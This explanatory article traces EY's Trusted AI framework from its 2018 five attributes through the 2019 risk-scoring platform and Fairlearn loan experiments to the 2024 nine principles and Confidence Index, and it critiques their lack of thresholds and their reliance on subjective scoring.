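# EY's Trusted AI framework: origins, principles and evolution

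## The 2018 framework and its five attributes

The Trusted AI framework is a set of guidelines from the accounting firm EY (Ernst & Young) for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. EY published it in September 2018 in an eight-page paper called *How do you teach AI the value of trust?* The paper lists five attributes that an AI system needs to keep people's trust: performance, lack of bias, transparency, resiliency and explainability. It also sets out a way of working, four conditions for new projects and six governance practices.

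EY is one of the Big Four, the accounting firms that audit most of the world's large listed companies. Bramwell (2026), in *EY Global Revenue Grows to $57 Billion in FY 2026*, ranks it third in the world by size. The name covers a network of legally separate member firms, and the central company, Ernst & Young Global Limited, serves no clients. Auditing is only part of the business. EY (2025) reported revenue of $53.2 billion for the year to June 2025, including $17.9 billion from assurance, $16.4 billion from consulting and $12.7 billion from tax.

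Assurance differs from consulting (which EY called advisory in 2018) in who relies on the result, though both involve professionals going through a client's systems. Under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), a practitioner giving assurance gathers enough evidence to state a conclusion about how something measures up against criteria, or benchmarks. The conclusion is for people other than the party responsible for the thing under examination. It can take the form of reasonable assurance, which is a positive opinion, or limited assurance, a weaker statement about whether anything came to light that suggests a material error. The IAASB excludes consulting from its definition of assurance.

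If a bank hires EY to design controls for a model that scores loan applications, EY is advising, and the bank can ignore the advice. In an assurance engagement, the bank hires a firm to examine those controls against a stated benchmark and sign a report for outsiders. The signing firm has to be independent, which is difficult if it designed the controls.

The 2018 framework offered general advice. In its standard disclaimer on the back page, EY warns readers not to treat the paper as professional advice.

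### Why an accounting firm took up AI risk

EY's reasons were partly commercial. In January 2018 EY (2018) named Keith Strier to lead its AI advisory services, a job that covered offerings, market messaging and investments. EY already credited him with an "EY Trusted Algorithm framework", which looks like a forerunner, judging by its name. Later that year, in the companion piece *What is intelligence without trust?*, EY described clients who kept AI to low-risk work, often only for insights, and blamed a lack of trust for the slow pace. More trust would lead to more AI projects, and so to more work for advisers.

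EY also had a professional reason, since auditors check companies' controls. It argued in the companion piece that managing AI risk takes controls, policies and processes similar to those companies already use for people.

The evidence that distrust was holding AI back is weaker than EY suggested. In May 2018, EY (2018) published a poll of 122 business leaders at a San Francisco conference. Of these, 80% named a shortage of skilled people as an obstacle to a company-wide AI programme, 53% named poor integration of AI results into business processes, 48% named weak managerial understanding and sponsorship, and another 48% named untrusted or low-quality data. When EY (2019) announced a tool for scoring AI risk the following April, its Trusted AI leader called a lack of trust "the leading barrier to the adoption of AI", although distrust had only tied for third in the poll and concerned data.

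KPMG, another of the Big Four, also saw a market here. It launched its own framework, AI In Control, in early 2019 and worked with mathematician Cathy O'Neil's algorithm-auditing company, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *KPMG launches framework to help businesses gain greater confidence* (2019).

Cathy Cobey, a chartered professional accountant and certified information systems auditor, was EY Global Trusted AI Advisory Leader and ran a team working on the ethics and control of AI and autonomous systems. Her EY profile lists 25 years as a technology risk adviser and a master's degree in accounting from the University of Waterloo. In her contribution to the 2018 paper, which the title echoes, she compares teaching AI to raising a child, because developers have to teach both the task and the social norms around it.

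Strier, the other named lead, came from digital strategy consulting and has a law degree. The profile *Keith Strier* on EY's website credits him with "a framework for designing trust into AI systems". Neither profile mentions research in machine learning, but Nigel Duffy, Cobey's co-author on the companion piece, has a PhD in machine learning theory.

EY's framework dates from 2018, although EY has also published the text under a 2021 date. The paper carries a 2018 copyright, and the web version by EY's head of assurance innovation, *How do you teach AI the value of trust?* (Boillet, 2018), is dated 3 September 2018. The trade publication CFO also reported a September release, and in April 2019 Strier said that the framework "was launched last year". EY's current profile of Cobey lists the article under 10 March 2021, with her name first. The later copy has nearly the same wording, so 2021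 is the date of a reissue.

### The five attributes

EY defines performance as outcomes that match what stakeholders expect, at "a desired level of precision and consistency". The companion piece's example of a failure is a trading firm that lost US$440 million in 45 minutes because of a software glitch. EY does not say that the software used machine learning, so the example is about automation in general, but it shows how quickly an unattended system can lose money.

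On bias, EY names three places where it can start: who is on the development team, the data, and the training methods. Developers have to identify these biases and address them in the design. The paper adds that they should consider the needs of everyone the system affects and promote a positive effect on society, which is a much larger demand than removing bias. EY's example of failure is a photo-sharing service whose algorithm tagged pictures in racially offensive ways. (The paper's text labels this attribute "bias" and its diagram says "unbiased". They are the same attribute.)

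In EY's 2018 framework, transparency meant that end users should be told when an AI system is involved, choose how far to interact with it, and be asked for consent to the capture and use of data. EY gives no example of a failure. A hypothetical one is a customer who types her medical history into a chat window, believing that a nurse is reading it, while the company keeps the text to train its software.

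EY uses "resiliency" to mean that an organisation secures its data and algorithms against unauthorised access, corruption and adversarial attack, which is the deliberate alteration of an input to make a model err. EY cites researchers who changed a few pixels in a photo and got an image-recognition system to label a toy turtle as a gun. The 2018 definition does not mention recovery after something goes wrong, although the word "resiliency" usually suggests it.

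Explainability requires that the people who run the system can understand its training methods and decision criteria. The organisation should document both so that human operators can challenge and validate them. EY again gives no example of a failure, though the companion piece comes close to one. Financial regulators were scrutinising machine-learning models, and EY teams built "challenger" models that could replicate a client's model for testing. A bank that could not tell its regulator why its model had turned an applicant down would fail on explainability. A challenger model helps more with testing than with explanation, because it can reproduce a model's decisions without showing the reasons for them.

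EY's framework puts openness about how a system works under explainability, though much writing on AI ethics calls it transparency. A system can have either of EY's attributes without the other. A chatbot that identifies itself as AI and asks for consent is transparent in EY's sense, even if nobody can explain its answers. A lender with a fully documented credit model is not transparent if it never tells applicants that a model is scoring them.

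### The systems view

EY wanted its clients to apply these attributes to the whole system, not just the model. Its systems view covers data sources, sensors, firmware, software, hardware, user interfaces, networks, and the people who operate and use the system. Safety engineers have analysed whole systems for decades, although EY called this emphasis unique.

The paper's illustration is a driverless bus approaching a stop sign. EY breaks the stop into seven actions, each of which can fail:

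1. See and recognise the stop sign.
2. Scan the surroundings.
3. Determine the distance to the sign by GPS.
4. Assess the current speed.
5. Calculate the braking pressure.
6. Apply the brakes.
7. Adjust as conditions change.

EY gives no figures for this example, but suppose the bus is travelling at 10 metres per second and the sign is 25 metres away. To stop at the sign with steady braking, the bus must decelerate at v²/2d, where v is the speed and d the distance. That is 100/50, or 2 metres per second squared. If a GPS error of ten metres makes the distance read as 35, the formula gives 1.43, the brakes deliver exactly that, and the bus stops ten metres past the sign. The camera, software, speed sensor and brakes all worked, and the sign-recognition model would have passed a test on its own. The last step could still stop the bus in time, but only if it corrects the braking using something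 other than the same GPS reading.

Small failure rates also add up. If each of the seven steps works 99 times in 100, and the failures are independent, the whole sequence works about 93 times in 100.

EY concludes that trust is "achieved, sustained or lost at the system level", and that passengers have to trust every component. The first claim is right. The second is true of a system with no backups, but engineers build in backups so that one bad sensor does not determine the outcome. EY's example leaves out redundancy, though it is the obvious remedy for the single points of failure that EY warns about.

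### Design, governance and supervision

According to EY, an organisation achieves trusted AI by keeping the five attributes in mind throughout a continuous three-part process. In purposeful design, the organisation combines robotic, intelligent and autonomous capabilities in the right balance for a well-defined business goal, considering context, constraints, readiness and risks. In agile governance, it tracks new social, regulatory, reputational and ethical issues and adjusts its rules for the system's uses, architecture, data, training and monitoring in response. In vigilant supervision, it continuously monitors and fine-tunes the system to keep performance reliable, find and fix bias, and promote transparency and inclusiveness.

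According to Boillet, the adjectives make the process specific to AI. Design has to be purposeful because AI is moving into decisions that only humans used to make. Governance has to be agile because the technology changes quickly, and supervision has to be vigilant because an AI system keeps learning after release. Many models, however, stay fixed until a developer retrains them. Their accuracy can still slip as the world changes, so there is still reason to monitor them.

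The paper's diagram places this process around the life cycle of an AI system, from identifying the problem through acquiring and preparing data, modelling, training and validation to deployment and monitoring. It also labels four groups of risk: design, data, algorithmic and performance. EY doesn't define them in the text, but they seem to follow the life cycle. The companion piece discusses using AI to rank job applicants. Setting such a tool to find people who resemble past hires would be a design risk. The hiring records would be a data risk if they reflected years of bias against women and minorities. An algorithmic risk would arise in training if the model learned to favour some stand-in for sex or race. Performance risk would come after release, if the job changed and the rankings were no longer useful.

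### Four conditions and six practices

Before any of this, EY wants a project to meet four conditions, each "to the degree required" for its use. The ethics condition requires the system and the people who build and run it to comply with ethical and social norms and with corporate values. Social responsibility means considering the system's effects on the environment and on people's finances, health and well-being, including lost jobs and discrimination. Accountability and explainability are a single condition, which requires that a named individual answers for the system and that the operator can explain how it reaches decisions, how it changes as it learns and whether it treats subgroups consistently. Reliability means that the system does what its makers intended and that they keep testing it in operation.

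The conditions and the attributes partly overlap. Explainability is on both lists, and reliability is close to performance. Bias and transparency come under ethics. Security, one of the five attributes, is missing from the conditions. A clear line of accountability to one person is a condition but not an attribute, so a system could in principle have all five attributes without anyone being accountable for it.

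Outside readers seem to have been unsure which list was the framework. CFO summarised the four conditions and the governance practices but left out the five attributes. In 2019 the trade article *EY launches advanced tool to assess trustworthiness of AI technology* called the conditions the framework's "core pillars", while VentureBeat's *Ernst & Young introduce AI trust measurement tool* described the framework mainly through the practices.

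EY recommended six of these practices:

- An AI ethics board with members from fields such as law, philosophy, privacy and science, which advises independently and answers to the board of directors.
- Design standards, including a code of conduct. These could settle, for instance, whether the company will build autonomous agents capable of physically harming people.
- An inventory of every algorithm in the organisation, with an impact assessment for each. Boillet notes that this can turn up "orphan" systems that nobody oversees.
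- Validation tools to check that algorithms are accurate and fair, and to track changes in how they reach decisions.
- Training for executives and developers on the legal and ethical issues and on their duty to protect users' rights.
- Independent audits of ethics and design by a third party, covering governance and controls across the whole life cycle.

Boillet says EY had observed these practices among its clients, but names no client and gives no results. Independent audit is the closest of these practices to assurance. The auditor would test a system against international standards and the organisation's own AI and technology policies, and a company with weak policies would find the policy test easy to pass.

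### No thresholds, no tests, no tie-breaker

EY wrote the paper for executives and said the first step in reducing AI risk was to make people aware of it. The paper holds up well as a list of risks. The turtle, the hiring records and the bus involve different problems, and a company that checked only its model's accuracy could miss all three.

The framework is much less useful for deciding whether a particular system is good enough. It refers to "a desired level of precision" but doesn't say who sets that level. A model that wrongly rejects one good applicant in twenty may satisfy the lender but not the applicants. EY also doesn't say how much bias is too much, which attacks a system should withstand, or how an operator would demonstrate an understanding of the decision criteria. In the IAASB's terms, the five attributes are subjects for measurement that still lack criteria, so two competent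 reviewers could both cite the framework and reach opposite conclusions about the same loan model.

EY comes closest to setting a threshold in the companion piece, where it tells companies to match controls to the risk of the use. Software that tags personal photos, for example, needs less scrutiny than software that detects pedestrians. This principle is sensible and ranks uses against one another, but it doesn't set a standard that either must meet. EY first tried to quantify risk with its scoring tool of April 2019.

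EY also did not rank the five attributes or say what to do when they conflict, as they often do, so a company using the framework would have to decide for itself. A bank, for example, might have to choose between a credit model that predicts defaults more accurately and a simpler one that its staff can explain. It may need data on applicants' race to check the model for racial bias, but the transparency attribute allows applicants to withhold that data. Publishing the decision criteria in enough detail for outsiders to challenge them could also help fraudsters game them.

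## The 2019 risk-scoring platform and the framework in use to 2023

On 9 April 2019, seven months after publishing the framework, EY (2019) announced the EY Trusted AI Platform, a tool to quantify AI risk. It was a web application for developers, risk staff and the executives who sponsor AI projects, and it ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. EY planned to release it that year, either as a standalone product or as a managed service, and to keep adding risk metrics and monitoring tools.

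EY called the platform "the first solution designed to help enterprises quantify the impact and trustworthiness" of AI systems. Other organisations were already assessing AI by then. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley et al., 2021) cites a 2018 impact assessment by ECP, a Dutch technology forum. But an impact assessment doesn't have to produce a number, so EY's platform could still have been the first to score AI systems.

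### Three scores and how they combine

On its product page, EY describes three scores, which an analytical model calculates from users' answers to online assessments.

Technical risk depends on a system's technologies, operating environment and degree of autonomy. A model that drafts a decision for a person to check should presumably score lower than one that acts alone.

Stakeholder risk covers the system's goals and its possible financial, emotional and physical effects on users inside and outside the organisation. It also includes reputational, regulatory and legal risk. (In the April announcement, EY counted the system's objective towards technical risk instead. The product page's arrangement makes more sense, because the same face-matching software can do far more damage in a police investigation than in a photo album.)

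Control effectiveness measures whether the organisation has controls and whether they work in practice.

EY multiplies technical risk by stakeholder risk, then reduces the result according to the controls to get the residual risk. Auditors were already used to separating the risk a business faces before controls from the risk left afterwards.

The platform showed a residual risk score for each AI system in a company's portfolio, which the company could compare with its own risk tolerance. That tolerance served as a threshold, which the 2018 framework lacked. But because the company set the threshold itself, it could decide to tolerate more risk if it was in a hurry.

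### An illustration with invented numbers

EY also promised that the platform could forecast how a design change would affect risk, for instance if a system gained new functions or more autonomy. EY's announcement and product page give no formula, scales or weights, so what follows is an illustration with an invented formula and invented numbers:

Residual risk = T × I × (1 − C)

Here T is technical risk from 0 to 10, I is a stakeholder multiplier from 1 to 3, and C is control effectiveness from 0 to 1. Suppose a bank's model recommends whether to approve each loan, and a loan officer decides. The bank is considering letting the model reject applicants on its own.

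| Design | T | I | C | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer decides | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Model decides, controls equally effective | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Model decides, controls weaker without the officer | 6 | 2 | 0.4 | 7.2 |

Autonomy raises the technical score from 4 to 6, which by itself increases residual risk by half. Removing the officer's review also lowers control effectiveness, and together the two changes more than double residual risk. To get back to the original 3.2, the bank would have to raise control effectiveness to about 0.73. Before the redesign, it can weigh the cost of those controls against the salaries it expects to save.

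A different formula could change which system looks riskier. Suppose a loan model has a risk of 12 before controls and a control effectiveness of 0.7, while a chatbot has 5 and 0.2. If controls remove a percentage of the risk, as in the table, the chatbot is riskier, at 4.0 against 3.6. If each tenth of control effectiveness instead takes one point off the risk, the loan model is riskier, at 5 against 3. EY describes controls only as a "mitigating factor", which fits both methods.

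*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), a paper on the EU's AI Act, accepts that designers will choose different weights and aggregation rules for trustworthiness scores, but argues that they should declare and justify those choices so that oversight bodies can audit the trade-offs. EY's product page doesn't do this.

### Problems with the design

The score depends on users' own answers, and a team that wants its project approved has a reason to answer optimistically. If the bank's developers in the last row of the table understated technical risk and impact by 20% each and overstated control effectiveness by 20%, residual risk would fall from 7.2 to 4.0, because multiplying the inputs compounds the errors.

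Even honest users could easily give the same system different stakeholder scores if they have different risks in mind. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) observed a multinational company for 12 months and found that research staff tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff thought of financial or contractual ones.

EY's reliance on judgement was not unusual. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) says that ethical risk assessment is often done only once and measured subjectively. Victoria Matthews, an independent researcher, writes that companies rely heavily on subjective scores for likelihood and impact, and that technical teams add more subjectivity when they translate the results for executives. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) supports developers' testing of their own models but argues that developers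 can't earn trust by vouching for themselves. That objection matters most if a company shows its score to outsiders. A rough score can still help a company decide internally which systems need attention.

A single number can also hide a severe weakness. On the invented scales, a medical device with T = 5, I = 3 and C = 0.9 has a residual risk of 1.5, as does a spam filter with T = 3, I = 1 and C = 0.5. If the controls on both fail completely, the device's risk rises to 15 and the filter's only to 3. EY let users drill down from the total to its causes, which would reveal the difference, but an executive comparing only totals across a portfolio would miss it.

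Nor is it clear how the score relates to the five attributes. EY says that it based the scoring model on the 2018 framework, but its list of inputs doesn't follow them. Cobey's article about the platform, ERP Today's *AI and trust getting it right the first time*, instead uses the four groups of risk that EY had labelled but not defined in 2018:

- Algorithmic risks include inadequate models, biased outcomes and "black box" logic.
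- Data risks come from poor, biased or unrepresentative data.
- Design risks include unknown limitations, a mismatch with stakeholders' expectations and the subversion of human agency.
- Performance risks include tasks beyond the system's abilities, drift over time and adversarial attacks.

Bias appears in two of these groups. Protection against attack, which EY had called resiliency, comes under performance. Meeting stakeholders' expectations, which EY had called performance, now comes under design. Telling users about the AI and asking for their consent, which EY called transparency in 2018, has no obvious place. A bank with a residual risk of 7.2 could not tell from the total which attribute its system lacked.

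### Little outside evidence

EY doesn't appear to have named a client that used the platform or published a client's results. No outside researcher seems to have tested whether systems with high scores later cause more harm. Trade coverage such as *EY launches advanced tool to assess trustworthiness of AI technology* reported the announcement. Mökander and Floridi list EY's 2018 work among the accounting firms' procedures for auditing AI, and say that research had not yet established how feasible and effective different auditing procedures were.

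The best public data come from EY's work with Fairlearn, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness in models. In 2020 Microsoft reported that EY had tried Fairlearn on a lending model EY had built from banks' mortgage data. EY cut the gap between men and women in positive loan decisions from 15.3 percentage points to 0.43.

Dudík, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe a loan experiment in more detail in *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit*, a joint Microsoft and EY white paper. They took more than 300,000 loan applications, trained a model on 70% of them to predict default, and tested it on the rest. Although the model didn't take sex as an input, it wrongly rejected 35% of the men and 27% of the women who would have repaid.

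Setting a separate cut-off for each sex closed the gap, but it would require a lender to use the applicant's sex in its decision, which US credit law forbids. Repeatedly reweighting the training data and retraining the model cut the gap to one point without using sex at the time of the decision. The error rate, an average of the rates of wrong rejections and wrong approvals, stayed at 32%. The team warned that using sex even in training might cause legal problems.

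At the platform's launch, Strier said that a neural network trained on biased data "may be impossible to fix". The experiment suggests that he was too pessimistic about some models, although the team used decision trees, which are easier to retrain than a large neural network.

All of this evidence concerns Fairlearn and does not test EY's risk score, though the two may have been connected. Kumar (2020), in *EY platform uses Fairlearn to help customers gain trust in AI*, a short help page from a software reseller, says that the platform used Azure's fairness tools. If so, measurements may have supplemented users' answers, but EY's product page mentions only the answers.

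EY's *How a global biopharma became a leader in ethical AI* comes closest to reporting a client result. It describes how EY used a "global responsible AI framework" to review an unnamed drug company's AI governance. EY interviewed staff, read documents and examined a sample of projects, including one for early disease detection. It found that the company did not always follow its own principles when managing project risks. The review also led the company to see that it needed a central inventory of its AI systems, a practice EY had recommended in 2018.

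EY reports no risk score from this review and doesn't mention the platform. It also prints two versions of a quotation from the client's AI governance lead, one about "the EY assessment" and the other about "the EY audit". This is careless for an accounting firm, because the choice of word blurs the difference between advice and assurance.

EY still had the platform's product page online in 2026, but by late that year its US site was using the name "Trusted AI" differently. EY's *Trusted AI that helps organizations scale with confidence* describes Trusted AI as the outcome when a company can demonstrate that AI-enabled decisions are governed, secure, explainable, observable, accountable and aligned with business objectives. The page includes no risk score and does not list lack of bias among these qualities.

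### The advisory board

In September 2019 EY (2019) announced an AI Advisory Board under Nigel Duffy, its global AI leader. The members were Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bristol; Lise Getoor, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford; and Reid Blackman, a former philosophy academic who ran a consultancy. EY scheduled the first meeting for London in October, six months after it announced the platform and too late for the board to shape the original scoring model.

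The board fell short of the independent ethics board that EY had recommended to clients in 2018. It had no lawyer, an EY executive led it, and EY didn't mention any reporting line to its directors. EY doesn't seem to have published the board's advice either, so it is hard to know whether the board changed anything. (Floridi is the same researcher who, with Mökander, later wrote that procedures like EY's lacked research support.)

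In the same month, EY joined the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops best practices for AI. Digital Catapult (2019), which joined at the same time, dates the news to 24 September. According to the Partnership's *New Partners To Bolster Perspective For Responsible AI*, the 11 new partners brought its membership to 100 organisations. In his statement on EY's joining, Duffy complained that people talked a lot about the dangers of unethical AI and too little about what practitioners should do.

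### Tasks for data scientists in 2023

In July 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, two of EY's UK specialists still listed the five attributes as EY's framework, with slightly different wording such as "high-performing" for performance (Setiawan and Pijselman, 2023). *Trusted AI* turns transparency, explainability and fairness into tasks for data scientists, and leaves resilience and performance for a future article.

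Transparency mainly requires documentation that non-technical readers can follow. It should cover the business case, intended use, data, model and system architecture. Setiawan and Pijselman recommend datasheets to describe datasets and model cards to describe models. Their definition of transparency still includes telling people when AI is in use, but it is much broader than EY's 2018 definition, which put documentation under explainability.

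For explainability, they suggest two methods that work with many kinds of model. One, LIME, explains a single prediction by fitting a simpler model around it. For a picture of a flower, it hides different parts of the image and records how the classification changes to find which parts mattered most. Microsoft describes a test by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of LIME's creators, who deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Many machine-learning experts trusted the model, and fewer than half mentioned the background as a possible factor. After seeing the explanations, they understood that the model relied on the snow.

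The other method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory to divide a prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of flu with no symptoms, 40% with sneezing alone, 30% with fever alone and 80% with both. Sneezing adds 30 points if it is counted before fever and 50 if it is counted after, so its contribution is the average, 40. Fever adds 20 or 40, for an average of 30. The two contributions add up to the full 70-point rise from 10% to 80%.

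Setiawan and Pijselman give three measures of fairness. Statistical parity is the difference between groups' rates of favourable outcomes, and disparate impact is the ratio of those rates. Equality of odds compares true-positive and false-positive rates, much as the Fairlearn experiment did. In their loan example, a model approves 60% of middle-aged applicants and 50% of everyone else. They give the disparate impact as 0.8, but 50/60 is about 0.83. The rounding matters because, under a common US rule of thumb in hiring, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

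They also write that a statistical parity value of 0 shows a model to be fair. This is too strong, because a bank could approve half its male applicants on their finances and half its female applicants by lottery, and the value would still be 0. Elsewhere they acknowledge that fairness measures often rest on incompatible assumptions, and they advise each organisation to define fairness for its own use. The article explains what to calculate, but organisations still have to decide what result is good enough.

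The article's methods are mostly for models that predict or classify. A lender can compare approval rates or check which inputs led to a rejection, but a chatbot's free-form answer has no single approval rate and may draw on a long conversation. Setiawan and Pijselman mention trust in generative AI only as a topic they would like to explore later.

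## From five attributes to nine principles, 2023 to 2024

Two months after Setiawan and Pijselman postponed discussing generative AI to a later article, EY had its own generative AI tool. On 13 September 2023, EY launched EY.ai, a collection of AI tools, consulting services and partnerships with technology companies (EY, 2023). EY put its investment at US$1.4 billion. EY said it had spent 18 months developing the platform, and CFO Dive reported that the money was part of a wider technology pledge from 2021, so the launch was not simply a reaction to ChatGPT.

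The launch included EYQ, which EY called a "secure, large language model", the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A pilot group of 4,200 technology staff had already tried it. According to Microsoft's *AI the EY way*, EYQ uses OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. When CIO Dive asked about the training data, EY did not answer before publication.

EY's *How to implement generative AI for 400,000 employees* explains that the firm wanted to keep staff from putting confidential material into outside tools. EY also connected the model to chosen sets of documents so that the system could look up relevant passages before answering. EY reports 115,000 monthly users, and Microsoft gives a later figure of more than 167,000. EY, which in 2018 had mostly advised clients on how to run AI, was now running a very large system itself, on another company's model.

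### Nine principles

By May 2024 EY had a new list of nine responsible AI principles: accountability, data protection, reliability, security, transparency, explainability, fairness, compliance and sustainability. EY says its teams follow these principles when developing and using AI. Most of them came from the 2018 paper, where some were attributes and others were conditions for starting a project.

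| 2018 | 2024 | What changed in EY's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliability | Almost nothing, except that systems must now perform "continually" |
| Resiliency | Security | Little in the short definition; the longer text adds recovery after an attack or accident |
| Bias | Fairness | The short definition drops the sources of bias and keeps the needs of everyone affected |
| Transparency | Transparency | Disclosure of a system's purpose, design and impact replaces notice, choice and consent |
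| Explainability | Explainability | "Appropriate levels of explanation" replace documented training methods and decision criteria |
| Accountability (a condition) | Accountability | "Unambiguous ownership" replaces a clear line to one individual |
| Social responsibility (a condition) | Sustainability | EY adds human rights, economic value and future generations |
| Consent and data security, within other attributes | Data protection | Lawful, confidential and ethical use of data becomes a separate principle |
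| Respect for the law, within the governance practices | Compliance | Laws, regulations and professional standards become a separate principle |

For the public, the most important change is to transparency. End users should now get enough information to "understand, evaluate and correctly employ" the system, which replaces the notice and choice that EY asked for in 2018. A patient typing symptoms into a chat window might get a better description of the software, but the definition no longer includes a choice about using it. EY also moved documentation from explainability to transparency, where Setiawan and Pijselman had already put it.

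Accountability also became looser. EY's *Responsible AI principles*, the long version of the list, allows individuals, organisations or other entities to be accountable, so a company could comply without naming a person. But EY now asks teams to record difficult choices. If a team gives up some explainability for better performance, it should write down why, who decided and when. EY still doesn't say which principle should take priority, but a reviewer could at least find out who made the choice.

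EY also kept the three-part process of purposeful design, agile governance and vigilant supervision, which forms a ring around the nine principles in its diagram. EY called these parts steps in the 2018 paper, "core principles" in its web version and "values" by May 2024. It reused some of the old text under new headings. Under compliance, EY commits to tracking emerging social, regulatory and ethical issues and feeding them into governance, which is nearly its 2018 definition of agile governance.

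### How much generative AI explains

Generative AI accounts for several new passages in the long version:

- Under security, EY warns about prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a system instructions that override its intended use. The attacker can type them directly or hide them in material that the system will read.
- Under explainability, EY suggests tracing the data that a system refers to in its output, partly so that people can spot unintentional bias.
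- Under compliance, EY warns that a model may reproduce copyrighted training material.
- EY also warns that generated code may include open-source code whose licence requires the result to be open source too. A bank that put such code into its own payments software could face a demand to publish that software.

These additions are useful, but they are examples within the principles. None of the nine principles is specific to generative AI, and accountability, social responsibility and legal compliance all appeared somewhere in the 2018 paper. Parts of the long version still suit older systems better than generative AI. For reliability, EY suggests measuring precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. If a spam filter flags 50 emails and 45 are spam, its precision is 90%. Precision can't be calculated this way for a chatbot's summary of a contract. EY concedes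 in a footnote that the measure works only for predictions that sort things into categories. For language models, it suggests a numerical measure of distance but doesn't name one.

EY also says that it checked its definitions against texts from NIST, the US standards agency; the International Organization for Standardization (ISO); the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; and the European Union's high-level expert group on AI. These texts probably explain more of the list. The expert group's 2019 guidelines already included privacy, accountability, and social and environmental well-being. EY's definition of AI closely follows the OECD's 2023 revision, which added "content" to the outputs an AI system can produce, so generative AI may have influenced EY partly through the standards.

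EY also says it checked the principles against its own Confidence Index. But it built the index on those principles, so their agreement is not evidence for either.

Not every part of the firm has adopted the new list. EY's *Responsible AI*, a Swiss page for financial institutions, still presents the Trusted AI framework with its five attributes, in wording close to the 2018 article. It states that end users must be able to give or refuse informed consent, a requirement that EY's global definition of transparency no longer mentions.

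### The Confidence Index

EY promised a Confidence Index at the 2023 launch and described it in a discussion paper dated 10 May 2024 (EY, 2024). Assessors use questionnaires and measurements to rate their confidence in a system as low, medium or high on eight of the nine principles. They also rate how relevant each principle is to the business, considering financial losses, operational efficiency, the experience of citizens or internal users, and compliance. Compliance, the ninth principle, counts towards relevance but gets no confidence rating of its own.

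The company then turns its risk appetite, meaning how much risk it will accept, into a matrix of minimum confidence levels. A system that falls below a minimum is not ready to launch, or needs repairs if it is already running.

Suppose a bank applies this process to a model that approves loans. In the table, the confidence needed comes from EY's sample matrix, and the other ratings are invented.

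| Principle | Relevance | Confidence needed | Confidence found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | High | High | High | Pass |
| Fairness | High | High | Medium | Fail |
| Explainability | High | High | High | Pass |
| Data protection | High | High | High | Pass |
| Reliability | High | High | High | Pass |
| Security | Medium | High | High | Pass |
| Sustainability | Low | Low | Medium | Pass |
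| Transparency | High | Medium | Medium | Pass |

The answer is no-go because of fairness. This improves on the single risk score of 2019 because strong security can't make up for weak fairness, and the bank knows what it has to fix.

The bank could, however, change the ratings instead of the model. If managers rated fairness as only medium in relevance, the same model would pass with medium confidence. They could also lower the minimum confidence, because EY expects companies to tailor the matrix. Even in EY's sample matrix, the bank needs the same confidence for six of the eight principles whether relevance is medium or high. Transparency never needs more than medium confidence, even when its relevance is high.

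EY also combines the ratings of many systems into a view of the whole organisation, including an average for each principle. If most of the bank's systems rate high on fairness, the average may again look acceptable even though the loan model fails.

A system's risk tier determines how much checking it gets after launch. EY bases the tier on the system's highest business impact under any principle and on how complex or unfamiliar the system is. In EY's sample schedule, high-risk systems are reviewed every year and monitored monthly, medium-risk systems are reviewed every two years and monitored quarterly, and low-risk systems are reviewed every three years and monitored yearly. The loan model would be high risk if it were moderately complex, but only medium risk if it were simple, even if it could harm many applicants.

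A change of data, model, technology or use can trigger a new assessment before the three years are up, as can an incident or a new regulation. After a model change, EY would revisit its confidence in everything except accountability. Replacing GPT-4 with a newer model in a tool like EYQ would therefore restart most of the assessment.

### The loan example

EY illustrates the fairness rating with a model used for loan decisions. The model's equalized odds difference between women and men was 6.3%. EY reduced it to 0.2%, while the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks applicants, fell by 1% in relative terms.

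Equalized odds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires a model to treat groups alike once people's true outcomes are taken into account. For loans, the condition is:

P(approve | woman, outcome) = P(approve | man, outcome)

Equalized odds requires equal approval rates across groups, both among people who would repay and among people who would default. In the earlier Microsoft and EY white paper, Dudík and colleagues measure departures from it by the larger of the two gaps. Suppose a bank approves 90% of the women and 86% of the men who would repay, and 30% of the women and 36% of the men who would default. The gaps are 4 and 6 percentage points, so the equalized odds difference is 6 points.

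AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repays. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. EY doesn't report the starting value, but a relative fall of 1% would lower an AUC of 0.70 to 0.693. The model would then correctly rank about seven fewer of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a person who repays.

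EY closed the gap with threshold optimisation, which sets separate cut-offs for women and men, as Dudík and colleagues had done in 2020. Moving a cut-off changes the approval rates both for people who would repay and for people who would default. Matching both rates between women and men can therefore require some randomness, which Hardt and colleagues allow, so two women with identical scores could get different decisions.

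EY doesn't mention in its example that US credit law forbids lenders from using this method. A US bank that copied it could raise its fairness rating by breaking the law, and its dashboard wouldn't show the violation because compliance has no confidence rating.

The result's precision is also doubtful. When Dudík and colleagues used the same method, they got an equalized odds difference of 1 percentage point with a margin of error of about 2 points, even with more than 90,000 test applications. EY gives no margin of error for its 0.2%. The reduction from 6.3% is probably real, but the remaining gap could be larger than reported.

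A bigger omission is that EY never gives the index's confidence rating, before or after the repair, even though calculating the rating after the repair was one of its stated aims. Readers can't tell whether 6.3% meant low or medium confidence, or how small a gap has to be for high confidence. The matrix sets a minimum rating, but EY doesn't explain how to convert a measurement into a rating, so it has only partly solved the 2018 framework's lack of thresholds.

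### Two definitions of fairness

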